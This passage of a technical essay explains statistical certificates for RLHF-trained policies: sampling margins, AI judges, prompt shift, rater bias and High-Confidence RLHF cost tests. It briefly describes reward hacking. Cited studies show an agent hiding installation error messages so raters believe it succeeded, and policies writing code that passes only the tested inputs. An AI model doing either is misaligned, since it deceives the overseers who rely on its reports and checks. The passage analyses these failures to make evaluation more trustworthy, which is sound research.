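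Choosing among several policies widens the margin slightly. If raters score 1,000 responses from each of 20 checkpoints and the developer keeps the best one, the margin becomes √[ln(20/0.05)/2,000], or 0.055. The increase comes from the complexity KL of ln 20. The developer can avoid this increase and use fewer ratings by choosing the checkpoint some other way, even with a flawed reward model, and then collecting 1,000 new ratings for that checkpoint alone. The margin is then 0.039 again, and a poor choice only lowers the certified reward.

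A developer who keeps training and retesting until the policy passes has more chances to pass by luck, so each test needs new ratings and its own share of the allowed 5% failure probability. If the first test uses half of the 5%, the second uses half of what is left, and so on, the margin at the tenth test is 0.07.

Raters often find it easier to compare two responses than to assign a number. The same inequality applies to comparisons if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If the new policy wins 54% of 1,000 comparisons with the reference policy, the developer can be 95% confident that its true win rate is above 50%.

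An automatic judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores many responses, and people rate a small sample of them. The estimate is the judge's average score plus the average difference between the human ratings and the judge's scores on that sample. Xiang and colleagues explain that the estimate is biased if the human ratings are of an older model's responses and the judge's errors differ between the two models. If all the responses come from the finished policy, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is.

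A good judge makes the differences small, but this tightens the certificate only if the inequality uses their measured variance. Hoeffding's inequality uses only their range, which is −1 to 1, so it would double the margin to 0.077. The empirical Bernstein inequality does use the variance. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives a margin of about 0.026 for 1,000 ratings, plus a small allowance for the judge's average.

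Landesberg and Narayan tested a similar method that adjusts the judge's scores to match a small set of trusted labels. With trusted labels for 5% of responses, the adjusted scores for new responses ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of full labeling. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with the adjustment, but in none of 50 repetitions without it.

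They learned the adjustment from one policy's responses and checked it on a few trusted labels for each new policy. The check failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose average score was 0.31 too high. When the check fails, their rule is to collect new labels or make no claim about the policy's score. Their intervals performed well in experiments but are not strict certificates, because the method behind them is exact only for large samples.

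### Where a KL-based bound is still useful

To get fresh ratings, someone must run the policy and judge the results before the decision, which is sometimes impossible. The reward may be whether a patient recovers or a customer is still subscribed a year later, or the policy may be an agent whose mistakes would do real damage. The developer then has only the log of an older policy. If the new policy chooses from a few actions, or differs only slightly from the old one, the bounds of Sakhi and colleagues or their successors may still certify it.

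A bound on the policy KL can also cover policies that do not exist yet. Suppose a company certifies its reference policy once and then updates the model every night without new ratings. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most √(KL/2), where the KL is from the certified policy. At 0.01 nats the largest possible fall is 0.07, which could be acceptable, but at 2 nats it is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The company would have to measure the KL from the certified policy rather than from the previous night's, because many small changes could add up.

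The complexity KL is most useful when a program checks the answers. People cannot rate 1,000 responses from each of a million candidate policies, but a program can score every candidate the learner tries. The margin grows only with the square root of ln M, so even for a million candidates it would be 0.092. When the learner can adjust the weights continuously, a PAC-Bayes bound gives the same kind of guarantee if the weight change is compressible.

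Reweighting can reduce the number of labels needed to measure rare failures. To show directly that a policy fails less than once in a million responses, raters would have to check about 3 million outputs and find no failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling can estimate a rare event's probability with far fewer samples if the sampling distribution produces that event often. The number of samples needed depends on the KL between the target distribution restricted to the event and the sampling distribution. A developer could train a second model to fail in the same ways as the first, then weight its failures by their probability under the first. If 10% of the second model's outputs are failures, in the same proportions as the first model's, this KL is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But the estimate would leave out any kind of failure that the second model never produces.

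### A change of prompts

All these certificates apply only to prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Suppose that medical questions make up 1% of the evaluation prompts but 20% of users' prompts after release. If raters give the policy 0.2 on medical questions and 0.8 on everything else, its rated reward is 0.794 on the evaluation prompts and 0.68 on users' prompts. The difference is almost three times the margin of 0.039. Collecting more ratings on the same mix of evaluation prompts would only make the estimate of 0.794 more precise.

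For the error bound based on reference outputs, the KL between the two sets of prompts, about 0.43 nats here, adds to the policy KL. With a policy KL of 0.1 nats on the users' prompts, the highest possible error rate rises from 2.8% to about 11%.

For the reward-shift term, Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the change of prompts and one for the change of policy. The prompt factor is 2.2 if the reward model's training prompts had the old mix. When the policy has moved equally far on every prompt, the whole term is the product of both factors and √L, so with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 the bound is vacuous beyond 3.1 nats instead of 4.6.

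Methods based on logs have the same problem. A more general version of Haddouche and Sakhi's theorem allows the contexts to change from one round of logging to the next, but a log contains no evidence about kinds of context that appear only later.

A certificate based on fresh ratings is the easiest to update when the prompts change. A developer who expects more medical questions can include more of them in the test, or repeat the test on a sample of recent prompts. This works less well when the policy changes what people ask. In a conversation, each message depends partly on the previous replies, so scoring the new policy's single replies in an older model's conversations does not certify how the new policy's own conversations would go. For that, raters would have to hold conversations with the new policy and score each one as a whole.

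## From rated reward to true reward

Fresh ratings can certify the score that raters would give a policy. If raters overrate some of its responses, the policy's true reward may be lower than the certified score, and collecting more ratings does not correct this error.

### Why ratings alone are not enough

In the flattery example, raters give the flattering answer 0.8, and a policy that flatters 80% of the time has a rated reward of 0.741. Suppose the developer does not know whether that answer is actually worth 0.8, or only 0.3 because raters overrate it. The policy's true reward is then either 0.741 or 0.339. Ratings cannot settle which, for three reasons:

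1. Raters give the same scores whether the answer is worth 0.8 or 0.3, so any set of ratings is equally probable either way.
2. The developer calculates the certificate from the ratings alone, so its value also has the same distribution either way.
3. A 95% certificate must be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the answer is worth. If the answer is worth 0.3, the certified reward can exceed 0.339 at most 5% of the time.

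The distribution is the same either way, so the 5% limit also applies if the answer really is worth 0.8. The developer can therefore almost never certify more than 0.339, even when the raters are entirely right. This argument does not depend on the number of ratings, the complexity KL or the policy KL. The 0.339 limit falls to 0.10 if the flattering answer might be worth nothing, and to zero if every answer might be worth nothing.

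Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an analyst who wants to know what share of texts are toxic but sees only language models' yes-or-no reports. If nothing limits the models' errors, the reports could be unrelated to the truth, so every share from 0 to 1 is consistent with them. A valid 95% confidence interval must then cover that whole range at least 90% of the time, however many texts the models label. Assuming that toxic texts are at least as likely as harmless ones to get a "toxic" report does not help, because both kinds of text could still be equally likely to get one.

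Asking several AI judges does not avoid the problem, because we cannot detect from their scores an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). They write each judge's score as the response's true quality plus that judge's error. If the true quality is 0.2 lower than we thought and every judge's error is 0.2 higher, all the scores stay the same, and so do the differences between judges.

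A panel whose judges agree more can be less accurate. Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 0.05, and we measure their disagreement by the average squared distance from the panel's mean score. If an error they all share contributes 0.04 of that 0.05 and the rest is independent, the mean score has an error variance of 0.042 and the expected disagreement is 0.008. If their errors are fully independent, the mean score's error variance falls to 0.01, but the expected disagreement rises to 0.04.

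*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a similar result for human raters. In its model, each rater has a bias toward some declared attribute of a response, such as length. If enough raters have judged the same comparisons, the votes determine how much more biased one rater is than another, but not the average bias. This is because raising every rater's bias by c and lowering the reward for the attribute by c leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

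Ferrara and colleagues' training method can still remove most of a shared bias. In one test, simulated raters preferred answers signed with names that suggested a particular gender and race. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favored signature from about 0.5 to 0.96, and the new method removed 81–95% of that shift. This worked because the researchers assumed that the policy should use the favored signature as often as the reference policy does. They call this assumption a normative choice and acknowledge that the labels do not determine it. With real raters, the method removed about half of the increase in length that DPO produced, but the votes cannot show whether the longer answers were better.

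*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any behavior, including rating, is consistent with any goal if we assume nothing about how well people pursue their goals. For example, someone who always picks the flattering answer may want flattery and choose well, or may want criticism and choose as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior favoring short descriptions does not rule out the stranger explanation, because in any reasonable programming language the two explanations have descriptions of about the same length. Such a prior made the PAC-Bayes bounds for language models possible, but in a PAC-Bayes bound the prior only has to limit how well a hypothesis can fit the sample by luck. Here both explanations fit perfectly, however much behavior we observe.

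### Putting a limit on the bias

The negative argument is strongest when the raters' bias could be anything, which few people believe. If a developer assumes that raters overrate no response by more than B, subtracting B from a certificate of rated reward gives a certificate of true reward. In the flattery example, suppose 1,000 fresh ratings average 0.741, with a margin of 0.039 for sampling error. With B = 0.5, the certified true reward is 0.202, which is a valid lower bound because the actual value is 0.339. With B = 0.1, the certified value would be 0.602, which is far too high, and the developer could not discover the mistake from any number of ratings.

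The policy KL can help if the assumption concerns the reference policy's responses instead. Suppose the developer knows that raters overrate these responses by 0.005 on average, and that the bias is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.163. At a KL of 3.2 nats, the σ√(2KL) bound then limits the trained policy's average bias to about 0.42, and the certified true reward rises from 0.202 to about 0.28. But the developer cannot get either number from ratings alone.

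Some evidence suggests that the bias may not be small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction rather than just adding noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. If harm has a single correct answer, at least one of the two majorities was wrong on each of those prompts, though this result does not show which.

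Certifying only an improvement over an older system avoids the problem only if the judge's bias affects both systems equally and so cancels. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new system gives good responses 65% of the time and the old one 63%. If the judge recognizes good responses three percentage points less often when they are in the new system's style, the new system appears to be 0.25 percentage points worse. A judge that favored the new style by as much could make a worse system look better. RLHF makes unequal bias more likely, because training favors whatever the judge overrates.

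Knowing why raters make mistakes can also help. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installing software hides the error messages when the installation fails. If raters assume that no message means no error, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favors the behavior that looks best to the raters.

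A developer can learn more from ratings by knowing what raters see and what they infer from it. Suppose raters who see no error message think that success and a hidden failure are equally likely, and rate the result 0.5. Success might be worth 0.9 and a hidden failure 0.1, or both might be worth 0.5. If hidden and visible failures are equally bad, ratings of visible failures let the developer tell which values are correct. Lang and colleagues prove that such knowledge sometimes determines the value of every outcome up to a constant, but that the ambiguity remains in other realistic cases. The developer also has to get the raters' beliefs right, and cannot confirm them from ratings alone.

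Another approach is to test an AI judge for particular biases and allow for the ones found. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) derives a guarantee this way, but warns that the guarantee can mislead if the tests miss a bias larger than any they measure.

### Outside measurements of quality

Checking some judgments against the truth can replace an assumed limit with a measured one. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a policy's responses. Chen and colleagues show how to bound the share of good responses if we know that the judge rejects at least a fraction b of the bad ones. Since the judge rejects 10% of all responses, at most 0.1/b of all responses can be bad, and no tighter bound is possible without further information. If the judge catches at least 80% of bad responses, at least 87.5% of all responses are good. If it catches at least half, at least 80%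 are good. If we know only that it catches at least one in ten, the lower bound on the share of good responses is zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's average score using its measured error rates on good and bad responses. This requires a sample with true labels, which must be much larger if the judge is little better than chance.

The judge's error rates also have to hold for the trained policy's responses. A judge might catch 80% of the reference policy's bad responses and almost none of the trained policy's, because training against the judge removes the kinds it catches. The developer therefore needs true labels for some of the trained policy's responses, and those labels can certify the true reward by themselves.

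Afrin and Shihab propose a certificate for cases where the developer has two imperfect outside measures of quality. One measure is not enough, because its random errors cannot be distinguished from errors that all the judges share. In a simulation where the panel's error variance was 0.625, comparing the panel with one noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.626, while using two measures with independent errors gave 0.623.

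The method uses two responses to each of m prompts. For each of two outside measures, it subtracts the measure from the panel's score on each response, then takes the difference between the two results, which cancels any error common to all responses to that prompt. Half the product of the two differences, averaged over prompts, estimates the variance of the panel's error among responses to the same prompt. Hoeffding's inequality adds a correction for the limited number of prompts. Bernstein's inequality then turns the variance and the largest possible error into a limit on how much the panel overrates the best-scoring of K responses, apart from any error common to the whole prompt.

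The estimate is correct on average if the outside measures' errors average zero on every prompt and are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's. If both measures instead overrate flattery in the same way as the panel, all the differences can be zero, and so can the estimated variance, which makes the certificate look best when the assumption fails completely. Because errors common to a whole prompt cancel, the method can bound how much worse the selected response is than the best one available, but it cannot certify the selected response's true reward.

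Afrin and Shihab tested the certificate on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Their two outside measures were an exact check of the answer and a reward model kept out of the panels. They computed 855 certificates for different combinations of judges, selection rules and numbers of responses. All were valid, but none gave a tighter bound than the range of possible scores. The median variance estimate was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of responses the correction added about 0.61. They calculate that reducing the correction to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

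Even that many pairs would not make the certificate useful for 32 responses at their settings, because Bernstein's inequality also includes a term for rare large errors. That term is about 4.8, although the error cannot exceed 2. They also tried a tighter inequality, but it would not help enough because a panel with a small variance can still make serious mistakes. For example, a panel that gives full marks to a worthless answer 1.7% of the time and is otherwise exactly right has a variance of 0.017. The chance of finding at least one such answer among 32 responses is about 43%.

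The assumption about the outside measures is also hard to meet without an answer key. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation is hard to explain if both models track quality. The certificate therefore depends on a pair of measures that may not exist for open-ended responses.

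### Tasks with checkable answers

A developer with an answer key can get a simpler certificate by checking the selected answer to each of 80 new problems and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the share that are correct. The margin is 0.137 at 95% confidence, and there is no judge's bias to account for. For the same reason, the PAC-Bayes bounds for verifiable rewards certify true reward when correctness is all the developer wants.

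Answer keys also let researchers measure how a judge's bias changes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model on tasks with known answers, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. The researchers used the answer key only to check all 25,600 responses in each run. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's actual accuracy, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge, at least on average and in a short run. The result does not show that the same judge would remain accurate on questions without an answer key.

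A checker can also miss errors. Unit tests run a program on only some of its possible inputs, and an answer key may accept a correct number that came from faulty reasoning. A formal proof checker is stricter, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In each case, a certificate computed from the checker's verdicts bounds how often the policy passes the check, which may be more often than it does what the developer wants.

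The calculation by Chen and colleagues applies here too. If a policy's programs pass 95% of the time and the tests catch at least half of all faulty programs, at most 10% of the programs are faulty. If training has taught the policy to write programs that work only on the tested inputs, the tests may catch far fewer of the faulty ones, and the bound can become vacuous. But this gap is easier to investigate than a bias in people's taste. Engineers can write new tests that played no part in training, or examine a random sample of the programs that passed. For advice on a business plan, the closest equivalent is to wait and see how the business does, which also depends on luck and the owner's decisions.

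### Certifying a learned measure of harm

Many safety goals have no set of correct answers to check outputs against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) introduces High-Confidence RLHF, which bases its guarantee on a learned measure instead. The method trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm. It then trains a policy for high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the policy's average cost below a threshold.

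The guarantee comes from a final test on prompts that the developer set aside. The cost model scores the policy's responses to these prompts, and Student's t-test gives an upper bound on their expected cost:

average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on the allowed failure probability δ. The method returns the policy if this bound is below the threshold, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a policy whose expected cost is above the threshold is at most δ. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the added margin is only about 2% of a standard deviation.

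The t-test assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for a large sample unless the costs have very heavy tails. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the test if the costs are bounded. They also assume that the prompts do not change after release.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the threshold on a larger test set. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained one policy at each of five thresholds. All five policies met their thresholds, while an earlier method without the final test missed the two strictest.

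All these results measure harm with the learned cost model. If that model assigns a low cost to some kind of harmful response, a policy can pass the test and still produce such responses, however many prompts the developer sets aside. As a partial check, GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of responses from the two methods and rated the high-confidence policy's response less harmful in 46 pairs and more harmful in 29. This suggests that the learned cost and GPT-4's ratings agree to some extent, but both models may miss the same kinds of harm.

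The threshold is also hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the model's predicted comparisons unchanged but could make a policy fail the test. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that an absolute threshold therefore needs a reference point from outside the comparisons. Requiring a given improvement over the reference policy avoids the need for one.

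Latham and Moharrami derive their own certificate for a policy's expected reward, as estimated from comparisons. The certificate assumes that the reward behind the raters' choices is a linear function of known features. If it isn't, the certificate must also allow for the reward model's error, which they note may not shrink with more comparisons.

Certificates for learned measures are still useful. Without the final test, a low average cost could mean that the developer was lucky with the prompts, that the cost model overlooks some harms, or both. The test limits the probability that a policy passes by luck alone. Anyone who doubts the certified policy can then concentrate on the cost model, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and examine each separately. If a policy fails the test, the developer has a reason to hold it back even before anyone settles whether the cost model is biased.

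The main danger is that people will read "safe with 90% confidence" as a statement about harm, when it is about the cost model's scores. If raters scored the harmfulness of the test responses directly, the cost model's errors would no longer affect the guarantee, but accounting for harms that raters cannot recognize would still require an outside check or an assumption.
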